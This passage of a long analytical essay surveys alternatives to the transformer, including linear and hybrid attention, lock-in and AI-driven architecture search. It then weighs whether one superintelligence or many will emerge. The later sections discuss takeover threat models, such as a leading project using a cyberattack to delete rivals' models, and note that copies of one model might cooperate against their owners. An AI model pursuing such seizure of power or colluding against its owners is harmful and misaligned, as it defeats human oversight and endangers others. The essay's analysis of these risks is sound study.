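Linear attention achieves a similar result by removing softmax from the attention formula. (*QK*ᵀ)*V* then equals *Q*(*K*ᵀ*V*), because the grouping in a matrix multiplication doesn't change the result. *K*ᵀ*V* is the same size for ten tokens as for a million. Researchers had working versions by 2020, but Raschka says these lost accuracy and that he never saw one in a leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download).

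Newer versions manage their memory better. Suppose a text gives a door code as 12 and later changes it to 47. A simple linear-attention memory adds the new value to the old one and returns 59. Gated DeltaNet looks up the old value first and adds only the difference, 35, so it returns 47. Its adjustable gates also control how quickly old information fades and how strongly a new token changes the memory.

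This saves a lot of memory. In Qwen3-Next, an experimental model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each head's DeltaNet memory is a table of 128 by 128 numbers, or 16,384 in total. Ordinary attention with heads of that size stores 256 numbers per token, so it takes up more space than the DeltaNet table after only 64 tokens.

### Hybrids and MiniMax's change of mind

A hybrid model replaces some attention layers with operations that need less computation. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026 with 397 billion parameters, uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. The DeltaNet layers carry a compressed version of the text, and the attention layers can retrieve exact details from much earlier in it. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that Alibaba first offered the hybrid as an alternative to its full-attention models,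 then moved it into its main model line.

The best evidence for hybrids comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Kimi Linear* that a hybrid with the same three-to-one mix beat full attention under matched conditions, on short and long inputs and after reinforcement learning. It used a refinement called Kimi Delta Attention, which lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates. Because three quarters of the layers have no growing store of keys and values, the model's total store is 75% smaller, and it can produce text up to six times as fast.

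MiniMax, another Chinese company, returned to full attention. Its M1 model of June 2025 used linear attention in most layers, but M2, released that October, used full attention in all 62. So many people asked why that Haohai Sun, who led M2's initial training, published *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which says that the company was still working on more efficient attention.

The main problem was that the weaknesses of hybrids appeared late. MiniMax's small hybrids did as well as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but a larger one was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where the answer depends on connecting several facts. For example, a clue on page 3 of a contract might determine which clause matters on page 90. MiniMax designed tests for this weakness and improved its hybrids on them, but an even larger model might still have revealed another.

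MiniMax also thought the software for efficient attention was immature, according to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* reports that MiniMax also tried and rejected a sliding-window hybrid, in which some layers read only the most recent tokens.

MiniMax's models did well with full attention for a while. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that M2.7 came close to the strongest closed models while using only about 10 billion parameters per token. But in June 2026, the company released M3, which has sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. Sparse attention keeps the scores and softmax but applies them only to a selected part of the earlier text. MiniMax says that with a million tokens of input, M3 uses a twentieth as much computation per token as M2. The company's next model, released in October, used sparse attention in every layer.

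MiniMax gave up full attention after all, though it hasn't returned to linear attention. Its experience is a good reason to distrust small tests of new architectures. It is weaker evidence against hybrids, because Moonshot has since made a very large one work.

### Diffusion and world models

Other researchers want to change how a model learns or writes. An ordinary language model produces one token at a time, while a diffusion language model starts with an answer made of blanks and fills in many of them at each step. In Raschka's example, a 2,000-token answer takes 64 steps instead of 2,000. Computation falls by a smaller proportion than the number of steps, because each step processes the whole answer.

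Diffusion could replace the usual way of generating text without replacing the transformer. Mercury 3, from the American startup Inception, is a commercial diffusion language model, and Inception described its first Mercury models as transformers. LLaDA, a diffusion research model from 2025, uses the transformer architecture of Meta's Llama 3 but lets each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones.

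The same is true of the best-known plan to move beyond language models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build world models, which predict how a situation will develop. He argues that predicting text isn't enough to understand the physical world. His preferred method, JEPA, predicts an abstract description of what comes next, so a model that learns from a video of a windy street doesn't have to predict the position of every leaf.

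Robots can use such predictions to choose their movements, as AquaWAM's model does under water. In 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, its researchers trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot data. It moved objects with robot arms in laboratories where it had never trained. V-JEPA 2 processes video with a vision transformer, so even if LeCun is right about what AI should learn to predict, transformers could still make the predictions.

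### What the largest open-weight models use

By late 2026, the largest open-weight models no longer used full attention in every layer. Raschka's gallery lists ten models from October and November 2026 with at least 500 billion parameters. These models reduce the computing resources that attention needs in three ways.

| Method | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer reads a selected part of the earlier text | 4 | GLM-5.4, Tencent's Hy4 |
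| Most layers read only recent tokens, and the rest use full attention | 4 | Meta's 816-billion-parameter model |
| Most layers use linear attention, and the rest use some form of ordinary attention | 2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index in early December, is also the one that departs furthest from the 2017 transformer design. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention. The other 24 used full attention in Kimi K3, released in July, but now use sparse attention, so the model has no layer in which every token can attend directly to all earlier tokens.

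Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Linear attention has now had a full-scale trial at that size, which it lacked a year earlier, and has performed well. K3 stores only 27 kilobytes of keys and values per token, about a tenth as much as Granite 4.1, although it has more than 90 times as many parameters. Part of that saving comes from compressing what the remaining attention layers store.

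Models without any attention are still rare. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counted 101 entries in a gallery of models at the start of September 2026. Fifteen combined attention with a form of linear attention, and seven used recurrent layers such as Mamba. Only one, a small model called xLSTM 7B, had no attention.

In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka remarks on how similar the leading models of 2024 and 2025 still were to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Many of the newer changes are variations on the same stack of layers. GLM-5.4, for example, runs its 28 middle layers twice. Whether one design dominates therefore depends on the level of detail considered. Nearly all of these models are stacks of layers that mix information between tokens and then process each token separately, but hardly any two companies mix the information in the same way.

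The leading closed laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, don't publish the designs of their best models. The "T" in GPT stands for "transformer", but the name is weak evidence of how each layer works.

### Lock-in and the hardware lottery

In a 1989 article in *The Economic Journal*, the economist W. Brian Arthur explained how a technology can win without being the best. In his model, people choose between technologies A and B one after another, in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

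Suppose developers who initially prefer technology A get 10 points of value from A and 8 from technology B, while those who initially prefer B get 8 from A and 10 from B. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds one point to its value. If A gets three adopters ahead, it is worth one point more than B even to developers who initially preferred B, so every later developer chooses A.

Before that point, each choice moves the lead up or down by one at random. Eventually one technology gets three ahead, after nine choices on average. One time in four, the contest ends after three choices because the first three developers happen to be of the same type.

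The better technology can lose. If B's value to B-minded developers rises from 10 points to 12, B becomes better on average. B-minded developers then choose A only once it is five ahead, while A-minded developers still choose B once it is three ahead. A wins with probability 3 / (3 + 5), or 37.5%.

Transformers gain points of this kind from fast software, from chips that suit them and from engineers who know how to train them. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, described the role of chips in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the important methods by the end of the 1980s, but the networks didn't become dominant until they could run on graphics chips, developed for video games. In 2012, Google used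 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, other researchers needed only two such cores and four graphics chips for the same task.

The transformer suited graphics chips unusually well. In training, an older recurrent network has to process a sentence word by word, while a transformer handles all the words together in a few large matrix multiplications, which these chips do very fast.

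Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Potts (2022) in *Podcast episode* that he expected the transformer's advantage to reinforce itself, because companies would build it into their hardware and make the alternatives harder to explore. He also thought that training very large models made companies cautious, because they have to plan years ahead and collect expensive equipment. *The Post-Transformer Era* quotes a related complaint from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that "scaling sucked out all the air in the room", so everyone started doing the same thing.

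But Arthur's model fits AI imperfectly. Developers in his model choose a design once and can never switch, while AI companies train new models every few months. They can also mix designs. A company that replaces three of every four attention layers can keep the rest of its model, most of its training methods and all of its chips, so a hybrid is a fairly easy way out of lock-in.

Nvidia's models are some evidence against the view that hardware alone explains the transformer's success. Nvidia makes most of the chips that run transformers, but it has released a series of models that replace most attention layers with other kinds. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra has 48 Mamba layers and 12 attention layers.

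### The case that transformers won on merit

By the middle of 2023, Gwern had catalogued dozens of attempts to reduce the computation that attention requires, and none had replaced the standard transformer outside a few niches. Some came from Google and other companies with plenty of chips and good engineers. Gwern also cites research in which improvements to the transformer turned out smaller than their inventors had reported.

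Lock-in could explain some of those failures, but there is also a mathematical reason for them. A memory of *b* bits has at most 2*ᵇ* possible states. If random lists of phone numbers contain more than *b* bits of information, at least two different lists must leave a model with that memory in the same state, so it can't reliably repeat the list it read. A model with attention can, because it keeps something for every entry. In 2024, Samy Jelassi and colleagues confirmed in *Repeat After Me* that transformers were much better than state-space models at copying text and looking up numbers in a phone book.

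Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof that the computation attention requires must grow with the square of the input's length. The proof relies on a common assumption in complexity theory and doesn't rule out faster approximations, but it means exact attention will need a lot of computation for very long inputs, even with better engineering.

These two limits make a good case for hybrids, which mix operations. Exact recall takes memory that grows with the input, and processing the input with little compute means discarding some of its information. A superintelligence would face the same choice, so it would probably also store some things exactly and compress others, as people do when they keep a notebook. The limits don't settle whether attention is the best way to do exact recall.

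Dubach quotes Sam Altman as betting that researchers will find another architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, says transformers are "pretty clearly not" the last technology in machine learning, according to the play-money prediction site Manifold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expects to need one or two more breakthroughs, such as better memory, but thinks today's kind of large model will remain a key component.

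### Architectures that AI discovers

AI could shorten the search. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Yixiu Liu et al., 2025) describes one attempt, a system called ASI-Arch. Language models proposed new designs, wrote the code, trained the networks, analysed the results and used them to propose more designs. After 1,773 experiments and about 20,000 hours of chip time, the system had found 106 designs that beat the human-made ones it started from. If the chips rented for $2 an hour, they would have cost only about $40,000.

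All the designs were forms of linear attention, so ASI-Arch searched within a family that people had already invented. The best ones mostly recombined familiar parts, such as gates and small convolutions. The networks were also tiny, with a few hundred million parameters at most, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has several thousand times as many. MiniMax's hybrids also looked fine in small tests. Until someone trains a few of the 106 designs at full scale, ASI-Arch is evidence that AI can do this kind of research, but not that it has found a successor to the transformer.

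Full-scale tests are the expensive part of developing a new design, and having more ideas doesn't make them cheaper. A more capable AI could help by learning to predict which designs that work in small models will also work in larger ones, which MiniMax's engineers couldn't do reliably.

AI could also weaken lock-in directly, by writing fast software for an unusual architecture in days. In Arthur's model, this would reduce the value of having many earlier adopters. If each adopter adds a tenth of a point instead of a whole one, B-minded developers in the first example don't choose A until it is 21 adopters ahead, which takes 441 choices on average instead of nine. Writing software this quickly would therefore let several designs coexist for much longer if different jobs suit different designs, but it would help one design win sooner if that design were best at everything.

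### The bet between Frankle and Rush

Rush has a bet on the transformer's future with Jonathan Frankle, who was then a computer scientist at Harvard. The proposition, according to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, is that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most standard tests of how well AI handles language. Frankle is betting that it will, and Rush is betting against him. As of early December 2026, the bet is undecided.

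Rush got the idea while preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years. He concluded that nothing important had changed in their core structure. But S4 was doing well on some tests, and he wanted to believe that a researcher with a small budget could still invent something radically new. Even so, he told Potts in October 2022 that he expected to lose.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, have increasingly agreed with him about that. In *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), they estimated the chance that transformers would still lead on most language benchmarks on the day of the bet. The forecast was 72% in October 2024, 90% at one point in 2025, and 98% by 22 November 2025, though only 19 people had made forecasts.

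Traders on Manifold were much less confident, giving Frankle a 56% chance in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. One trader who had backed Rush sold their position, saying that researchers would mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning. The gap between the two sites is hard to explain, since the bet's wording, "Transformer-like", is if anything looser than the other site's. Manifold uses play money, so there may have been too few traders who cared enough to correct the price. All of these forecasts predate Kimi K3.

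Longer-term forecasts also vary widely, and some come from tiny markets. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, which had six traders, put the chance at 15%. In September 2025, Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* put the chance that this model would be transformer-like at 63%.

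The bet may depend on whether a hybrid counts as "Transformer-like". One Manifold user asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small networks. The user reported that Rush counts them as transformers if the experts are transformers. Another user asked about hybrids, but nobody posted an answer from Rush or Frankle. In 2022, Potts asked whether Rush would lose the bet if the model used the usual kind of attention. Rush answered that they would have to figure it out, and that he would also need to talk to Frankle about diffusion models.

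There are sensible arguments for and against counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as a transformer. LeMagIT's *Kimi K3* explains that Kimi Delta Attention takes its compressed memory from Mamba-type models but keeps the transformer's queries, keys and values. Raschka classes Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear as transformers with state-space parts, and Nvidia's hybrids as state-space models with transformer parts. By his reading, Kimi K3.1 Pro should count for Frankle in the bet. But Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* treats a significant fusion of a transformer with other components as a new architecture, so the model might count as new on Manifold even if it is "Transformer-like" in the bet.

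A bigger problem is that closed models lead most language benchmarks. If OpenAI or Anthropic has replaced most of its attention layers without disclosing it, Frankle and Rush may not be able to tell on 1 January. Frankle has the stronger position, because Rush can win clearly only if a model with little or no attention leads most benchmarks, and no public evidence points to one. Rush was still right to take S4 seriously. Mamba developed from S4, Gated DeltaNet borrowed from Mamba, and the leading open-weight model now uses a refinement of Gated DeltaNet in 69 of its 93 layers.

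## One superintelligent system or many

Even if every laboratory adopted the same architecture, the world could end up with one superintelligence or millions. The best-known case for a single system comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxes and who gets which land.

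A superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would be a singleton, but so would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A singleton can also contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. It might do so little beyond enforcing a few rules that people would hardly notice it. A world full of separate AIs could therefore still be a singleton, as long as something above them could settle their disputes.

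Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. Part of the reason was historical. People have organised themselves into ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international alliances. But Bostrom also described a much faster route, which runs roughly like this:

1. One project's AI starts improving itself very quickly before any rival's does.
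2. By the time the rivals reach that point, the leader is powerful enough to stop them from catching up.
3. The leader uses that power.
4. Therefore a singleton forms.

The third premise is less obvious than it looks. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and didn't take over the world. Readers debated this case in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its army, territory and industry. The second reader's argument is stronger, so the example may show only that four years with a few bombs wasn't a big enough advantage. The argument for a single dominant system depends mostly on the second premise.

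### How long a lead has to be

Bostrom later gave an example in which a lead of six months is enough. Suppose an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", when it starts contributing more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to become superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would then have a superintelligent AI three months before its rival reached the crossover. Six months is a realistic lead by historical standards. In the six military and space technologies that Bostrom compared, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, the slower superpower was between one month and five years behind.

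Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, states the condition more generally in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026). The leader's capability has to double in much less time than the length of its lead. If every project's capability doubles every *T* months, and the leader started *L* months early, it is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*)

If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader only 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every three months, the leader is 4 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times.

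The formula assumes that improvement never gets easier or harder. The table shows what happens to a six-month lead under three invented growth patterns, where *t* is the number of months since a project began improving itself.

| Returns to self-improvement | Capability | Leader's advantage early on | Leader's advantage later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | *t*² | 4 times, when the leader is at 12 months | 1.2 times, at 66 months |
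| Constant | 2^(*t*/3) | 4 times, at 12 months | 4 times, at 66 months |
| Increasing | 12 / (12 − *t*) | 3 times, at 9 months | 61 times, at 11.9 months |

Capability has no unit, so the numbers only illustrate the patterns. A lead matters less if returns diminish and becomes overwhelming if they increase.

Millidge leans weakly towards diminishing returns. Steady improvements in language models have required repeatedly doubling the resources used to train them. Extra chips and power stations also take months or years to build, however intelligent the AI that orders them. Training a new model seems to take three to six months, so a project with a short lead would finish very few rounds of improvement before its rivals caught up. But an AI might improve without retraining, as GPT-6 Astra did in the bottle test when it got better control software.

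The leading laboratories are closely matched at the moment. On the simulated humanoid test, Claude Fable 5.2 beat the model OpenAI released in September 2026 and lost to the one OpenAI released in November. By that measure, Anthropic was less than three months behind, which is no longer than one training run. But this is only one test, and the laboratories may have better models they haven't released.

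Open models make the race closer still. Bostrom (2017) argued that a singleton becomes less likely if everyone has the same algorithms or source code, because they then differ mainly in computing power and data. Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, though few can afford enough chips to run it well.

This is decent evidence against a singleton in the near future, but Bostrom's theory also predicts a close race before anyone reaches the crossover. He compared the competitors to two cyclists climbing a hill, who stay close together until the first one gets over the top and accelerates down the other side.

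### From a lead to control

The first project to build superintelligence would still have to use it to gain power before the others catch up. Millidge thinks the quickest method would be a cyberattack on rival laboratories, which could delete their models or introduce bugs that are hard to find. A biological attack might take weeks or months to prepare. Winning elections or buying up all the computer chips would probably take too long. In each case the defenders would have AIs that were only slightly less capable, so the outcome depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence.

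One estimate in the reading group was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world through economic growth alone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even that increase would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and surprising jump in capability could give a project a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

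In 2014, the comparison was a 10,000-fold increase from $1 billion to $10 trillion. OpenAI's reported losses alone imply that it now spends at least $43 billion a year, so it would need an increase of about 230 times to reach $10 trillion. That is still a large increase, but it's no longer far beyond what people expect of superintelligence.

A leader could also grow steadily until it was too strong for anyone to resist. Large human organisations become inefficient because their members pursue their own interests and communicate slowly. Millidge expects AIs to have much less of this problem, since the parts of one AI could share the same goals and exchange terabytes of data per second instead of about a word per second. So an AI could keep benefiting from growth well beyond the size at which a company or an empire would stop benefiting.

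Millidge's main reason for expecting several powers anyway is that weaker powers can join forces against the leader. Suppose the leader has 30% of the world's military and economic strength and seven rivals have 10% each. The leader can beat any one or two of them, but it loses to four together. Experienced players of strategy games like *Civilization* ally against whoever is ahead, and in Millidge's experience they usually end up in two balanced blocs.

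Games exaggerate the effect, as Millidge partly acknowledges, because communication in them is instant and players mostly care about winning. Real AIs might prefer a deal that gave each a share of the world's resources in proportion to its strength. A deal that could be reliably enforced would create a singleton in Bostrom's sense, so several equally matched AIs could form one without any of them winning.

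In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects to the idea of a single project taking off. He argues that software improves slowly, as libraries of code grow and people learn more tricks, and that finding better ways to innovate is also very hard. He thought software might rival human abilities in centuries, which now looks far too slow. His view that progress comes from accumulating many people's tricks has held up better. For instance, the leading open-weight model builds on the work of several separate groups.

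### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler, who proposed the molecular assemblers discussed earlier, doubts that anyone needs an all-purpose superintelligent agent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services. Many systems would each do a limited job, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and some of them would have the job of developing new services. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could. His argument is roughly this:

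1. People value AI for the tasks it does.
2. Task-focused systems can cover every task, if some of them develop new systems whenever a task has none.
3. Such a collection is at least as easy to build as one agent that rewrites itself, and easier to test and correct.
4. Therefore people have little practical reason to build the agent.

Drexler is most persuasive on self-improvement. Researchers already use AI to improve AI through ordinary design, training and testing. If machines take over more of these steps, progress can become very fast without any single system modifying itself. Developers can also have independent AIs check each other's proposals for faults.

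Even so, he wrote that the dream of such an agent is so attractive that somebody will probably build it unless others actively prevent it.

The third premise is the weakest part of the argument. In 2019, a company that wanted translation, legal research and robot control had to develop or buy three different systems, so combining them in one agent looked like extra work. A single language model can now do all three jobs, so generality takes little extra work. Drexler accepted in 2023 that language models had significantly weakened this part of his case, though not decisively.

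His view of how people would organise AI has held up better than his view of how many kinds of model they would need. The coding agents in ENPIRE, which trained small policies for single tasks, came very close to being a service for developing services. One general model can provide many limited services.

### General ability from groups of agents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself.

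They use a financial report as an example. One agent takes on the job and asks a second to find company filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

Price is one reason to expect a patchwork of many systems. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, and a market for specialists develops. Shared communication standards let agents find and hire one another. As more agents join, the group's abilities might eventually cover everything that people do. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI of this kind as a "state of affairs" that might go unnoticed at first. They suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone.

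All this depends on the group becoming generally capable before any single member does. In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models failed at software tasks that would take a person three hours. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single models improve, they leave fewer gaps for others to fill.

Price is a stronger reason to expect groups of AI systems to last. A robot that stands up bottles all day doesn't need an expensive model with legal expertise. Even a superintelligence would have reason to give routine work to smaller models.

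Whether a patchwork of AI agents is one system or many depends on who makes the decisions. If one agent sets the goal and hands out the work, the group behaves much like a company with a chief executive, and it makes sense to count it as one system. If the agents trade for their own owners' benefit, the group is more like a market, with nobody in charge.

### Kelly's many kinds of mind

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the technology magazine *Wired*, rejects the idea that AI is climbing a ladder towards a single superior mind. His 2017 essay on the subject is The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. Intelligence, he says, combines many different abilities, and animals don't fit on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. His argument can be set out as follows:

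1. Intelligence has many dimensions.
2. No design can be the best in all of them, because being good at one thing has a cost elsewhere.
3. So a general mind can't do everything as well as specialised minds can.
4. Therefore AI will produce many kinds of mind, and none of them will be better than people at everything.

The last step doesn't follow, because a superintelligence only has to outperform people. A general AI can be better than any person at every task even if a specialised AI beats it at each one. For example, a language model that loses to a dedicated chess program could still beat a human champion.

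The first premise is true, but the dimensions seem to be less separate in AI than in animals. For example, language models that are better at coding are usually better at controlling robots too. Millidge also notes that AI ability, despite its odd gaps, is much more even across subjects than human ability. A language model can learn chemistry, Byzantine history and tax law in the same training run, while a person who knows a lot of chemistry usually hasn't studied the other two.

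Kelly's trade-offs do appear when speed, size and price count as dimensions. For example, GPT-6 Astra responds far too slowly to keep a drone level, but the tiny RAPTOR network does it easily. Some jobs need very small or fast AIs, so Kelly seems right that there will be many kinds, though he seems wrong that this rules out a general one.

He also rightly points out, in response to Bostrom's fast takeoff, that many problems need experiments as well as thought. A machine that thinks faster would still have to wait for cells to age in order to study how they do it. Two of ENPIRE's coding agents had the same problem on a small scale when they moved from simulation to real robots. Self-improvement could still be fast, since much AI research takes place inside computers, but using the results to control the world would be slower.

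### Levin's unfamiliar minds

The biologist Michael Levin of Tufts University expects even more variety than Kelly does, because his idea of a mind is much broader. In a 2022 paper on his Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere, Levin treats intelligence as the ability to reach a goal in more than one way. Cells and tissues have some of this ability. If a salamander loses a leg, the remaining cells build a new one and stop when it is complete. Levin compares minds by the size of the largest goal they can pursue. A bacterium's goals are limited to nearby sugar over the next few minutes, while a person can care about what happens on another continent in the next century.

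In 2020, Levin and his colleagues reported "xenobots", bodies less than a millimetre wide that they had built from frog cells in shapes evolved by a computer program. A year later, they reported that some xenobots pushed loose cells into piles that grew into new xenobots. In 2023, Levin's laboratory described "anthrobots", made from human windpipe cells. Some of these helped nerve cells in a dish grow back across a scratch.

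Levin expects engineers to combine living tissue, machinery and software in a vast number of ways, and many of the results to have minds unlike any that evolved. His prediction depends on a new kind of body bringing a new kind of mind. That seems reasonable for living tissue, because the cells that form the body also process its information. It is much less convincing for today's robots, because the same model, GPT-6 Astra, has controlled very different machines.

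The xenobots and anthrobots are also very far from superintelligent. Levin could be right that the future will have an enormous variety of simple minds, and a handful of nearly identical models could still do most of the difficult thinking.

### How different separate models are

If several companies each build a superintelligence, the systems may be less independent than they look. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed that neural networks are converging on the same way of representing the world. A network represents a picture or a piece of text as a list of numbers. The hypothesis is named after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, pictures and text are different shadows of the same reality, and networks trained on either will gradually learn to represent that reality.

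The researchers tested this by comparing which things different models treat as similar. Suppose that in one model, the three pictures closest to a picture of a cat show a dog, a fox and a tiger. In another model, they show a dog, a tiger and a sofa. Two of the three pictures match, so the models' score for the cat is 0.67. The average score over all the pictures measures how much the models agree.

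Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did best on standard tasks were also the most alike. They then gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, and measured what share of each item's ten nearest neighbours, out of about a thousand items, the two kinds of model had in common. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, where 1 would be full agreement and chance would give about 0.01. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a true difference. They also noted that robotics had no comparable standard way to represent the world.

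Later work has both supported and weakened the hypothesis. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell trained a program to translate one text model's representations into another's without any matching pairs to learn from. In the best cases, the translations had a similarity of 0.92 to the true representations, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Such translation would hardly be possible unless the two models arranged sentences in much the same pattern.

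But Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that some measures of similarity between models rise just because the networks get bigger. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, though models still agreed about which items were close neighbours. Sophia Koepke and colleagues found that even this agreement fell substantially between vision and language models when they used millions of items instead of about a thousand. The larger set tests finer distinctions, because a cat's nearest neighbours are probably just other animals among a thousand pictures but might be cats in the same pose among millions. Separate models therefore seem to share broad categories more than details.

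The similarity is easier to see in what language models write. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most of the 1,250 answers described it as either a river or a weaver. A thousand people would surely have come up with more than two main ideas. The researchers also used a program to measure how close the answers were in meaning, and the average similarity between different models was 71% to 82%, even for some pairs from American and Chinese companies. These percentages aren't the share of identical text, and some similarity is inevitable when the answers are about the same subject.

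Language models often make the same mistakes, which matters more than using the same metaphors. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked at random from the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. The mistakes of more accurate models tended to be more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

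Two AIs with the same picture of the world are still separate systems and can have different goals. But similarity affects how safe it is to rely on several AIs to keep each other in check. Bostrom warned that AIs built from the same template might all have the same flaw.

Suppose each of ten AIs has a 1% chance of a dangerous flaw. If they are copies, there is a 1% chance that all ten have it. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all ten are dangerous is practically zero (10⁻²⁰), but the chance that at least one is dangerous rises to 9.6%. Ten different designs are much safer if the good AIs can contain a bad one. If a single bad AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, ten copies of one design are safer.

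### Copies of one model in many bodies

Many machines will probably run the same model, given the shared robot policies and language models described earlier. Whether those machines form one system depends on how they share goals, memory and control. Four arrangements of a thousand robots, all running the same model, illustrate this.

| Arrangement | Who decides | One system or many |
|---|---|---|
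| A program in a data centre commands every robot | The program | One |
| Each robot serves a different household and keeps its own memories | Each robot | A thousand |
| Each robot decides for itself, but all of them learn from the same pooled experience | Each robot | A thousand, with much the same skills and habits |
| The robots have no contact with each other but are all working towards the same result | Each robot | A thousand, though they may act like one |

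Memory is the easiest of the three to share. Drexler used self-driving cars as an example. A thousand cars collect experience a thousand times as fast as one, and the company that trains them pays for the training only once. If 10,000 robots each work for ten hours a day, they gather more than eleven years of experience daily. But machines that pool their experience can still work for different people and compete with each other.

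Goals are harder to compare, because identical instructions can produce opposite aims. Two copies of a model told to "get the best price for your owner" are opponents if one owner is selling a house to the other, while two copies told to "get this bridge finished" are partners. Copies that share an aim might cooperate very well even without communicating, since each can predict the other by considering what it would do itself. Tomašev and colleagues list this as an advantage of groups made from one base model, because the members are less likely to work against each other, but it would also make it easier for the members to cooperate against their owners.

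Control can shift between one shared program and many separate machines from one hour to the next. A fleet of underwater robots might follow a single program while at the surface with a satellite link. When they dive and lose the link, each robot has to make its own decisions. After three months apart, the robots would have different memories and perhaps different ideas about how to carry out their orders.

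A thousand home robots that serve a thousand families are separate systems as long as each one follows its own family's instructions. But if the manufacturer can change all of them with one software update, then the manufacturer, or anyone who breaks into its computers, can turn them into a single system overnight.
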